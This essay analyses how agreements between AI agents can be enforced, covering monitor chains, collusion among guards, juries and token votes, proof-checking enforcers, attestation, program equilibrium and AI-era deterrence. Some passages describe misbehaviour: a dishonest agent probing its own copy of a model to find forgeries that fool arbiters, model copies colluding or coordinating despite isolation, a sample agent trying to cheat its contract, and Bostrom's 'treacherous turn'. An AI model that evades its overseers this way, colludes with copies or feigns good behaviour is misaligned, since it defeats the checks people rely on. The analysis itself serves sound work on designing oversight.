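At some level there is no money left to pay the monitors. They have no reason to investigate, so their verdict does not depend on what the monitor below them did. That monitor then gains nothing by investigating before it accuses, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the first monitor.

Rewards must still rise with each level, but they can rise more slowly if some monitors accuse whoever is below them without investigating, because those monitors punish every false accuser along with the honest ones. If an investigation costs 1 unit and no reward can exceed 10, Strulovici's formula gives growth of at least 2 per cent a level, so rewards that start at 1 unit pass the limit within 114 levels.

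The theorem assumes that monitors care only about money and that any two neighbours can complete a corrupt deal that benefits both, so it does not show that real chains of supervisors always fail. Strulovici notes that placing two or more monitors at each level might make collusion harder, although they would then have to decide jointly what they had found. He also sketches a version in which monitors that report nothing can be investigated too. In that version, punishments must grow without limit only if the probability of exposing a false accusation and the probability of exposing a false silence add up to less than 1. If both are 0.6, punishments need not grow without limit, though this alone does not prove that honest monitoring is possible.

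This exception may matter for AI arbiters, because an auditor can keep complete logs of a software arbiter's work and rerun the arbiter on the same evidence. People rarely allow that much inspection. But the audit works only if whoever supplies the logs supplies the real ones.

Strulovici concludes that enforcement depends on ethical behaviour, which is close to Hurwicz's reliance on intervenors, the guardians who value honest enforcement for its own sake. Rewards need to keep growing only until the chain reaches a monitor that everybody knows to be honest. In the table, if the third monitor were known to be honest, no reward below it would exceed 2.5 units. A short chain with one trustworthy monitor could therefore work where an endless chain of self-interested monitors cannot.

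### Collusion in a circle

Strulovici's theorem does not cover circles of guards, but he remarks that Hurwicz's arrangement seems vulnerable to collusion, partly because the guards indirectly control the guards who monitor them.

Guard 1 holds the 4 units that A and B have deposited. Guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Suppose each guard can fine the guard it watches 3 units. Guard 1 takes the deposits and offers guard 2 half a unit to say nothing. Guard 3 is supposed to fine guard 2 for accepting, but guard 1 can threaten to fine guard 3 for doing so. Guard 3 would then lose 3 units by fining guard 2 and nothing by staying silent, so guard 2 can safely accept the bribe. Guard 1 keeps 3.5 units and pays guard 3 nothing.

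The circle is safe if guard 2 refuses the bribe, or if customers can see that guard 1 is abusing its power over guard 3. In either case, its safety depends on something other than the circular arrangement. Levine and Modica's ring of auditors, which Strulovici mentions alongside Hurwicz's, also does not account for members who break the rules together.

Dividing the work among more guards doesn't necessarily increase what they have to lose. A single enforcer might lose 4 units of future fees if its customers left, and three guards sharing those fees would also lose 4 in total. So if guards who check one another can collude freely, they are no safer than one enforcer with the same total income. They can be safer if each charges its own fee, but customers then pay more.

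Corrupt deals are vulnerable because they are agreements that also need enforcing. Guard 2 could take the bribe and report the theft anyway, and guard 1 could not realistically sue. People who take bribes partly solve this problem by dealing with those they have known for a long time. AI arbiters might use a smart contract that holds the bribe and releases it once the deadline for complaints has passed. Any reliable way to bind A and B to their agreement could also bind the arbiters to a corrupt one, unless someone can prevent the arbiters from using it.

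### Failures that the layers share

Layers of arbiters can fail together without colluding. Suppose a deposit moves only if three arbiters approve, and each wrongly approves one fraudulent claim in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a fraudulent claim passes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

A shared flaw, such as a kind of forged document that none of the three arbiters can recognise, could make them all fail in 5 per cent of cases. If they fail independently as before in the other 95 per cent, the probability that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. Adding more layers reduces only the second term.

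| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three layers, independent mistakes | 0.001 |
| Three layers with the shared flaw | 0.051 |
| Ten layers with the shared flaw | 0.050 |
| Three layers, with the flaw in only two of them | 0.006 |

If three arbiters share a flaw, replacing one of them with an arbiter that lacks it helps far more than adding seven that have it. Extra layers also cause more legitimate claims to be rejected. If a claim must pass all three arbiters, and each independently rejects one legitimate claim in ten, 27 per cent of legitimate claims fail.

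Arbiters built on the same language model are likely to share flaws of this kind. They were trained on the same data, and an argument or hidden instruction that misleads one copy may well mislead the next. Giving each copy a different role, such as judge, appeal judge or auditor, changes its instructions but not the underlying model. The 5 per cent figure also covers only chance errors, whereas a dishonest agent can search for the flaw. If it can test forged documents on its own copy of the model, it can submit only those that work, so a flaw that rarely matters in ordinary cases becomes a reliable way to cheat.

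Arbiters that use different models can still share a flaw if they rely on the same evidence. In another part of Ruan's case study, a corrupted feed of sanctions data causes a compliance agent to misjudge 47 payment records. The agent reasons correctly from what it receives, so any reviewer reading the same feed would probably have agreed. Monitoring software detects the anomaly, and a further check shows that the data do not match a fingerprint published by the official registry. The agent then solves the problem by repeating the work with data from a separate provider.

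Copies of one model may also collude more easily, since each can guess what the others will do without exchanging a message. Designers cannot assume that separating the copies prevents them from communicating, either. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated with one another.

### Larger juries on appeal

In an appeal system, the last ruling replaces the earlier ones, unlike in a system where every layer must approve. If every arbiter errs one time in ten and the loser always appeals, the final ruling is wrong one time in ten, however many arbiters hear the case. An appeal improves the result only if the later arbiters are more accurate or harder to corrupt than the earlier ones.

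Kleros, an arbitration service on the Ethereum blockchain, tries to do this by enlarging the jury on appeal. It draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token, and each appeal goes to a jury of twice the previous size plus one. *Accord* (2026), a design for arbitration on the Solana blockchain, uses the same rule with a cap of 31 jurors. Under its default settings, the juries have 3, 7, 15 and 31 members. Whoever opens a round pays the jurors in advance, and an appellant also posts a bond and contributes to a bounty.

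The last column below is an illustration. It assumes that each juror is wrong three times in ten, independently of the rest.

| Jurors | Votes needed to win | Payment to open the round, in jurors' fees | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 22% |
| 7 | 4 | 15 | 13% |
| 15 | 8 | 31 | 5% |
| 31 | 16 | 63 | 1% |

Larger juries make mistakes less likely. They also make bribery less likely, because a briber has to buy 16 votes in the last round instead of 2 in the first. The gain in accuracy depends on the jurors being independent. If all 31 were copies of one model that always gave the same answer, the last verdict would still be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and anyone who could fool one juror could fool them all.

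Rising payments also discourage endless appeals, but they can deter justified ones too. If a juror's fee is 0.05 units, a party in a dispute over 2 units has to put up 3.15 units, or 63 fees, for the last round. *Accord* returns the bond, worth 31 fees, and pays a bounty for a successful appeal. But the bounties have reached only 4 fees by then, so a successful appellant would still lose 28 fees, or 1.4 units. For small agreements between agents, the first jury's decision may in practice be final.

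Appeals also depend on someone filing them. *Accord* points out that an attacker who benefits from a wrong first ruling can pay the victim to let the deadline pass. If nobody else is affected, this payment is much like a settlement. It does more harm when others rely on the ruling, such as platforms deciding which agents to admit, because the victim's price for staying silent reflects only its own loss.

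A system can also end a dispute without deciding it. *RAILS* closes a case as "unverifiable" if no escalation resolves it, and the payment does not clear. This is more honest than forcing a verdict from unclear evidence, but it can favour a dishonest buyer that already has the goods and has not paid.

### A contested vote by token holders

A service can let everyone who holds its token vote on disputed questions, instead of drawing a jury. UMA does this for Polymarket, a betting site. In March 2025, UMA settled a $7 million market on whether Donald Trump would accept a mineral deal with Ukraine before April. The market paid out on "yes", although the two countries had not confirmed any deal. Malwa (2025) reported for CoinDesk that Polymarket admitted the result was unexpected and the market had closed too soon, but that it stood by UMA's vote and refused refunds, saying this was not a "market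 failure".

In Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet*, a security researcher called Vladimir S. claimed that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all the votes, through three accounts to profit from a false result. Tenadome, a pseudonymous Polymarket user, disputed this in the same article, saying that the voters were the large holders who vote in every dispute, that most of them had links to UMA's team, and that they did not bet on Polymarket. Tenadome said they had ignored a clarification of the rules in order to collect their rewards and avoid penalties.

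The published reports do not settle which account is right, but the two point to different weaknesses. If Vladimir S. is right, someone with money on the outcome bought influence over the judge. If Tenadome is right, nobody needed to be corrupt. UMA rewards voters who side with the majority and penalises those who do not, so each voter does best to vote as it expects the others to. This works well when the truth is obvious enough that voters expect each other to vote for it. When they expect a wrong answer to win, they also expect a penalty for voting for the right one.

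During a later dispute that summer, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion and that token holders had a strong incentive to vote honestly, because a manipulated system would make their tokens worthless. This is the argument from future income again, and the threat is weak if one bad ruling hardly affects the token's price. DL News described disputes over outcomes as a regular occurrence. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* covered one in a market with $242 million in trading on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. The outcome flipped from the original "yes" after nine days and several disputes.

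Polymarket was a layer above the vote, since it could have refunded the bettors. By refusing, it made the ruling final. Bettors who thought the ruling was wrong could stop using the site, but that would not recover their losses. If Muttoni and Zhao's agents took their disputes to UMA, they would depend on the same voters.

### Appeals that end in a split

On Augur, another betting platform on Ethereum, token holders stake tokens on the result they consider correct, and others can dispute it by staking more. If the stakes in one dispute grow large enough, Augur splits, as a last resort, into several copies, one for each possible result. Token holders move their tokens into the copy they accept and cannot move them back.

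The threat of splitting a betting market into separate copies can deter an attack that a simple majority vote would let through, and it does not depend on any arbiter being right. Tokens in a copy that declares false results are worth little if nobody wants to bet there, so holders have a reason to choose the copy they expect honest users to join, even if a rich attacker holds most of the tokens. The attacker can control the false copy completely, but its tokens there may be almost worthless.

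The users thus become the last layer. They no longer have to persuade the majority, but they do have to agree on which copy to use. Like the platforms that decide whether to expel a thief, each user wants to do what the others do. If the disputed question is obscure, such as whether one agent's report met a vague standard, most users will not know the answer or care, and may follow whichever copy the largest companies choose. A split also disrupts everyone, so it suits rare disputes over large sums but not everyday disputes between agents.

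Splitting also works only for what exists inside the system. Each copy can have its own tokens and record of who won. But if A and B deposited dollars with a bank, there is still only one deposit after the split. The money belongs to A in one copy and to B in the other. The bank has to follow one of them, and its choice decides the dispute.

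## Enforcers built so that they cannot or will not cheat

A bank that must choose between two versions of a ledger can choose dishonestly. Some designers try to remove that choice by giving the enforcer's work to a program that only follows fixed rules. Others hope to build an enforcer that could cheat but does not want to. Either would end the regress by making premise 2 false, the premise that every enforcer would sometimes gain by misusing its choices.

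### A proof for every action

Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out in detail an enforcer that has no choices to make. It is a program that checks a proof before it lets an agent act. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission.

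The two sides first sign a contract in a formal language that a machine can check. It contains:

- **Clauses that must hold at every moment.** The agent may commit at most 2,000 EUR, including fees. The passport may go only to the designated consulate. Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- **A goal.** The agent must have confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa.
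- **An ending.** The agency receives 300 EUR if its agent reaches the goal. The family gets the 300 EUR back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

A program called the Airlock then takes custody of the passport and the 300 EUR, which is separate from the travel budget. The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock and has no network access of its own. It can affect the outside world only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a hotel, download mail, send the passport and claim the payment. The agent never sees the passport's contents.

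To use a tool, the agent submits a request with a proof. The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. Each tool comes with a description of everything that might happen when it runs. The agent must prove that every outcome in the description, including those partway through the action, satisfies all the clauses, whatever the facts it cannot see turn out to be. It must also prove that the description includes at least one outcome for the request. Otherwise, a request that the description did not cover would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check.

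In the sample session, the agent books the first night for 900 EUR. Suppose it then requests a second night at up to 1,200 EUR. The hotel may accept or refuse, so the total could be 900 or 2,100 EUR. The second figure exceeds the budget, so the statement is false and the agent cannot prove it. If the agent instead requests a night at up to 600 EUR, the total could be 900 or 1,500 EUR, and the proof is simple arithmetic. The family does not have to approve either booking or set a limit for each night.

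A small program called the checker tests each step of the proof against fixed rules of logic. Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is very hard. The agent, which nobody has to trust, therefore does the hard work, and the enforcer's task stays simple. The agent can also get its proofs from another AI system, because the checker tests only the proof.

The sample agent misbehaves repeatedly. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the request because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded 5. When an email claiming to come from the visa office asks for the passport at a new address, the Airlock refuses to send it there. The agent also tries to claim its payment before the consulate has granted the visa, and fails again. The Airlock can reject these requests without detecting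 the greed or the fraudulent email, because they lack a valid proof.

Once the agent can prove the goal, the Airlock releases the 300 EUR without asking the family. The family therefore cannot withhold the payment, and the agency cannot collect it early. Between requests, the Airlock checks whether waiting longer could leave too little time before the deadline. If so, it ends the contract and refunds the family.

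### What the proof leaves to trust

The main theorem is that, under seven assumptions, the clauses hold at every moment of the contract, whatever the agent does. The contract can start only in a state that satisfies the clauses. After that, the Airlock carries out only requests that come with a valid proof and routine steps that the parties' initial certificate has already shown to be safe. Neither can turn a state that satisfies the clauses into one that violates them, so every later state satisfies them too.

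The theorem also guarantees that, by the deadline, the Airlock starts either a payment to the agency or a refund to the family. It does not guarantee that the family gets its trip, because the agent may fail to find the proofs it needs. The Airlock also cannot make a bank complete a payment.

None of the assumptions requires the agent to be honest. The examples and the last column below are illustrations.

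| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract | Who could cause the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A faulty checker approves a booking over budget | The checker's developers |
| The Airlock runs as specified | An altered Airlock keeps the 300 EUR | Whoever builds or runs it |
| The agent cannot get around the Airlock | The agent reaches the passport directly and sends it elsewhere | The Airlock's provider |
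| The Airlock's routine steps are safe | It starts the refund too late | The author of those steps |
| The descriptions cover everything the tools may do | A payment service charges more than the cap | The service or the tool's developer |
| The records match the world | The hotel gives away a room it has confirmed | The hotel |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The bookings are valid but useless together | The parties |

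Unlike the program, the hotel and the payment service can choose what they do, and a proof cannot make a hotel hold a room. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails. For example, the Airlock could pay a refund from reserved funds if a payment service's statements did not match its own records. The researchers point out that an automatic remedy needs the same analysis as any other tool. An insurer could cover the loss instead, but the family would then need some way to make the insurer pay.

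The hotel rating also depends on judgment. When they sign, the parties choose an expert, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model, and the agency could test descriptions on its own copy to look for ones that do. Panels of AI arbiters have the same weakness, but the damage here is smaller because a misled expert can let a poor hotel through but cannot raise the budget, release the passport or take the 300 EUR.

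The approach works only for agreements that the parties can state precisely. It suits recurring operations such as payments and bookings well, and reviewed templates could save the parties much of the work. It does not suit a task like "Write a good research summary" unless an expert judges the summary, and then the expert is the real enforcer. Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their theorems in a form that a computer could check, but they have not yet measured how often agents find the necessary proofs in time, or at what cost.

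### The maker of the chip

The family also needs evidence that the machine is running the published Airlock and not a version that copies the passport. Hardware attestation is meant to provide this evidence. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key, which the chip's maker vouches for with a certificate. The family can then check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches that of the published code. Ciliberto and colleagues conclude that anyone can run an Airlock, because the parties check the program instead of the operator.

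But the certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker. Anyone with the maker's signing keys could certify a nonexistent chip and sign the fingerprint of an honest Airlock in that chip's name while another program held the money. The maker also writes the chip's low-level software and can change it through updates. Researchers have repeatedly reported weaknesses in attestation hardware, so even an honest maker's certificate is not conclusive.

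Attestation does not keep the machine running, either. An operator who switches it off may be unable to take the 300 EUR, but the family and the agency cannot get it while the machine is off, so the operator could demand a payment to switch it on again.

The chip maker is part of the last layer of enforcement, even though it never reads the contract. This is hardly a concern for a single trip, because a company that sells many chips would risk far more than 300 EUR by forging a statement. But the limit on how much an enforcer can be trusted with applies to the total it could take at once. If one company's chips protected most of the deposits in an economy of agents, that total could exceed the value of the company's future sales. A government could also order the company to hand over its keys.

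Muttoni and Zhao call their protocol for agents "trustless", but they recommend running its transactions on protected hardware of this kind.

### Who can overrule the code

Many computers run the same smart contract and compare the results, so it does not depend on one chip. It does depend on the people who run those computers, as the collapse of the DAO showed in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Its rules were a program, and its investors voted on what to finance. It held about a seventh of all ether, Ethereum's currency. Under its published terms, the code took priority over any description of it.

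In June 2016 someone used a flaw in the program to take about 3.6 million ether, worth tens of millions of dollars. The computers ran the code exactly as written. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter that the withdrawal was legitimate because the code allowed it. Nobody has established who wrote the letter.

The program's own rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write new software that moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could recover it. Most of the network adopted the software in July. A minority refused and continued using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

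Nothing in the DAO's code permitted this rescue. In Hurwicz's terms, the code defined the legal game, while the true game also included replacing the ledger. The people who ran the network used that power to return money to investors who had lost it, but they could also use it to take money from someone who had done nothing wrong.

Using the power, however, took weeks of public argument and permanently divided the network. Nobody would go through that over the 2 units in the contract between A and B, so for small agreements the code is close to final. It is least final for sums large enough to matter to the whole network.

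The developers of many smart contracts keep a key that lets them replace the code. Whoever holds that key can override the contract alone, which Ethereum's users could do only together. Before A and B deposit anything, they need to know whether such a key exists and who holds it.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Agents might not need a separate enforcer if each could read the other's program. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed the concept of program equilibrium. Each party submits a program that takes the other's program as input and then chooses a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither party would gain by submitting a different one.

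*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. In the running example, if A and B both submit CliqueBot, each earns 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once and have signed nothing. As with repeated dealing, many other outcomes are also equilibria, including mutual defection.

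CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two CliqueBots would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. The paper instead develops agents that look for proofs about each other. One such agent cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

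Two copies of this program can cooperate even though each first needs proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement that both agents cooperate. From the agents' code, one can prove that if a short proof of P exists, then P is true, because each agent would find that proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove this conditional statement can also prove P. The 2016 work extends the theorem to agents that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. When the limit is high enough, both agents find the proof and cooperate.

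Agents can also run each other's programs instead of proving things about them. In one design discussed in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), an agent usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, but with a small probability it cooperates without running a simulation. This keeps two such agents from simulating each other forever. If the probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. An agent that always defects against this design would earn 3 in the 5 per cent of cases where its opponent cooperates and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.1, compared with 2 if it submitted the same program as its opponent. With three agents, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so in the simple version of the design the simulations may never end.

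All of these programs work only if the code an agent shows is the code it runs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) assumes this in its formal setup, where every agent has a field that holds a valid copy of its own source code. Without that assumption, A could show B a copy of CliqueBot but run a program that defects. B would cooperate and earn 0, while A would earn 3. Even if A did run CliqueBot, A's owner might be able to change the move afterwards.

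The assumption of full transparency is especially demanding for agents built on language models. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, which companies often keep secret. Duclaux and colleagues call the assumption strong, since other agents may only be able to send questions to a deployed model. They extended the theory to agents with partial information about each other, and in their prisoner's dilemma experiments more information made more cooperation possible. But other agents can learn little from a model's answers about a move that its owner has programmed for one particular partner.

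*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that no procedure can verify every possible program, and proposes using language models to judge what an opponent's code is likely to do. This handles differences in wording better than CliqueBot does, but an opponent could write code that misleads the model. Reading the code also doesn't show whether the opponent runs it. Attestation could show that, but the two agents would then depend on a chip maker again.

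### Deposits and the party that holds them

Players cannot cooperate in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if they know which round is last. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, restore cooperation by giving each player something to lose at the end. After each round, the players see what everyone did and decide whether to pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary. A player that defects or refuses to pay loses its deposits, and everyone defects from then on. All other players get their deposits back after the last round.

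Suppose A and B play exactly three rounds and give each round 0.8 times the weight of the one before. The smallest deposits that work are 0.4 units after the first round and 0.6 after the second. The table shows what A can expect from each round onwards if B keeps to the agreement.

| Round | Deposit after the round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 4.64 | 4.44 |
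| 2 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | None | 3 | 3 |

In the last round, A earns 2 by cooperating and gets a refund of 1, for a total of 3, the same as it would earn by defecting. Slightly larger deposits would make cooperating strictly better in every round. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that in the prisoner's dilemma the final refund must be at least as large as the gain from defecting in the last round, here 3 − 2 = 1. This minimum doesn't depend on the number of rounds or on how much the players value the future.

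The first round needs no earlier deposit because defecting would spoil the two rounds that follow. With only two rounds, A would gain 1 by defecting in the first and lose at most 0.8 in the second, so no deposit paid after the first round could save the agreement. Two or three rounds were enough for most of the prisoner's dilemma games that Salizzoni and colleagues took from the literature.

A loses 0.24 units by having its money tied up, while cooperation raises its total from 2.44 to 4.88. In longer games the deposits can be very small. If A pays 0.1 units after each of 50 rounds, it builds up a stake of 5 units, but the discounted payments total at most 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 units. This is why the method works for many games besides the prisoner's dilemma, if they last long enough.

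Only the intermediary has to commit to anything, since paying is in the players' interest at every stage. It must see what the players did, keep the deposits safe and follow a refund rule fixed in advance. Salizzoni and colleagues write that their construction "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". Their intermediary takes no actions and receives no payoff in the game, so it has no opportunity to steal within the model.

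Just before the refund, a real holder has 2 units that belong to A and B. It could gain by keeping them, and it has no later round with A and B to lose. A and B were in the same position before there were deposits. As with any enforcer that earns its income from fees, only the loss of its other customers could deter it.

The rule for lost deposits can make matters worse. The theorem still holds if the intermediary keeps them, which Salizzoni and colleagues suggest as one way to pay for its services. But the intermediary then gains 1 unit whenever it falsely accuses A of defecting. If the money goes to B instead, B has a reason to make the false accusation. Destroying lost deposits removes both motives, but the intermediary could still steal the deposits it holds.

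If the holder posted a bond, someone else would have to hold it, as with the bonds that Myerson discussed for officials. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest using a smart contract as the intermediary but leave open how far it can replace a party that might fail. A smart contract can hold the money and apply the rule, but anyone who can change its code can override this. It cannot verify on its own whether A delivered an honest research summary, so someone still has to report that.

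### An AI that wants to enforce the agreement

An enforcer with the right goals would not need a large fee to keep it honest, and it could interpret vague terms that no proof checker can handle. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the possibility that rival powers might jointly build an AI to enforce their treaties. Such an AI would be an artificial version of Hurwicz's honest guardian, the intervenor.

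Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions run by advanced AI could keep the same goals for an extremely long time. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors have other values. An AI's goals are stored as digital data, which it can copy exactly and protect against errors. They concluded that if the world's major powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its purpose for millions of years. They were describing what the technology would make possible, and they assumed that the builders can give an AI the goals they intend.

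When the enforcer is an AI, trust in it depends mostly on that assumption. Attestation can show that the AI now running is the one the parties inspected, but not what it will do. The parties could test it in thousands of simulated disputes. But Bostrom's book also describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because it expects good behaviour to earn it more power, and stops once it no longer needs anyone's approval. An enforcer planning such a turn would be expected to do well in the tests, just as a loyal one would.

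The builders may also rig the enforcer. If A's engineers train it, B has reason to fear that they have hidden a condition under which it sides with A. Building it jointly reduces that risk only if B's engineers understand the training well enough to notice such a condition. B could have another AI examine the enforcer, but would then need to know whether that AI was honest.

Isolation offers little help when an AI has to stop a powerful country from breaking a treaty. The Airlock works without relying on an agent's goals, because the agent can act only through a few tools whose effects the parties have described in advance. A treaty enforcer needs much wider means, such as control over weapons or infrastructure, and nobody can describe all their possible effects in a formal contract. The parties would therefore have to rely on the AI's goals in the cases where a failure would be worst.

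How sure they need to be depends on how much they could lose. A and B could sign with any enforcer that was more likely than not to be honest. But if, for example, an honest treaty enforcer would improve each country's position by 1 unit and a disloyal one would reduce it by 99, each country would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that the enforcer was honest. No existing test of an AI's goals comes close to justifying that much confidence in a system more capable than the people testing it.

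Even a successful inspection covers only the version that the parties inspected. The enforcer will need updates, because it will contain mistakes and the parties' own AI systems will keep improving. If one country can install updates alone, that country controls the enforcer, whatever goals the AI had at first. If nobody can update it, the durability that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe makes its mistakes permanent too. If it updates itself, it has to keep its goals through every change, and the parties have to check each new version without being able to reject it. The parties could instead require unanimous approval for each update, but then any of them could block a repair that the others need, or demand something in return for approving it.

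## Mutual deterrence and shared veto as the last layer

If countries cannot agree on who may update a shared AI enforcer, they could instead enforce the agreement themselves through mutual deterrence or a shared veto.

### When a threat outweighs the gain

Suppose a party gains G by breaking an agreement, and the other side then retaliates with probability p, causing a loss of L. The party expects G − pL from the breach, so it has no expected net gain if G is at most pL. If, for example, G = 10 and L = 50, p must be at least 0.2 to remove the gain. If the party builds defences that halve L to 25, p must be at least 0.4. A purely defensive measure can therefore undo an agreement by shielding a violator from punishment.

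Retaliation happens only if the victim notices the breach, identifies the culprit, still has the means to strike back and decides to use them. If each of the first three has a 0.8 chance and the victim then decides to strike half the time, the chance of retaliation, p, is about 0.26. That is enough to deter when L is 50 but not when it is 25. Making the victim certain to notice the breach would raise p only to 0.32, whereas making it certain to strike would raise p to 0.51.

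It is easy to identify the culprit between two parties but harder among many. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only an unreliable signal of which one attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. Suppose A and C rob B equally often, and B knows that one of them robbed it but not which. If A starts robbing B three times as often, the chance that C was responsible falls from a half to a quarter, so C can rob B at less risk.

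Better evidence can even weaken deterrence. Suppose B retaliates only when it is at least 70 per cent sure, and a certain kind of evidence makes it 80 per cent sure, so it always retaliates on that evidence. Better forensics might split those cases equally into ones where B is 100 per cent sure and ones where it is 60 per cent sure. B would then retaliate in only half of them. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender can seek too much certainty in this way, and that it deters better if it can commit to a retaliation strategy in advance.

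The means of retaliation also have to survive the attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for a nuclear standoff in which a first strike wins a prize if it disarms the victim and otherwise brings retaliation. In the illustrative figures below, launching a strike reduces the striker's payoff by 1 unit and retaliation reduces it by 50.

| Chance that the strike disarms the victim | Smallest prize that makes it worthwhile |
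|---|---|
| 0.1 | 460 |
| 0.5 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 13.75 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 |

For a prize of 10, striking is worthwhile once the chance of disarming the target passes 0.85. A growing gap in capability can therefore end deterrence even if neither side changes its aims. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a race to build human-level AI has no equivalent of a second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain.

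The side that is pulling ahead can promise restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to convince its rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty, so that the rival has less reason to start a war. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, doubts that any earlier promise could bind the United States once it had such an advantage, when international pressure would no longer work. He raises the possibility of instructing the AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule, but he expects the United States to be reluctant to accept such a strict limit.

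The victim also has to want to retaliate, and in the opening example B would not have wanted to carry out its threat to destroy A's units. A threat is more believable if B can act before the breach is complete. Suppose B can give up 0.5 units to interrupt A's defection and return both agents to the 1 unit each earns from mutual defection. B would end with 0.5 units instead of 0, so it would interrupt. A would end with 1 unit instead of the 2 it would have earned by cooperating, so it does better to cooperate.

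When retaliation would ruin both sides, one side can still make a believable threat by raising the risk of an accident. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls Schelling's image of two adversaries holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can make an accident more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". If each side would lose 1,000 units in an accident, a step that brings a 1 per cent risk gives each an expected loss of 10. B would take that step to protect something worth 15 to it, and A would give up a gain of 8 to avoid it. The threat works because neither side has to choose the catastrophe, but sometimes the accident will happen.

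### A proposal for states that build AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published the best-known plan to apply deterrence to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The plan concerns governments and their AI projects, not agreements between AI agents. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

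Sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. States would not harden their projects against attack, so that the threat stays real. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

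Sabotage aims to prevent a violator's gain, which retaliation may leave intact. Suppose a project would bring a state G = 10, a rival stops it with probability p, and failure leaves the state C = 2 worse off than if it had never tried. The state gains on average from trying unless pC is at least (1 − p)G, so deterrence requires p to be at least 10/12, or about 0.83. If C is 0, only sabotage that is certain to succeed would deter it.

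Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made this objection. A state loses its programme whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race regardless. Such a state would have to spend heavily on defences, and it might choose less dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow and steer a race, but it is a weaker claim than saying sabotage would deter one.

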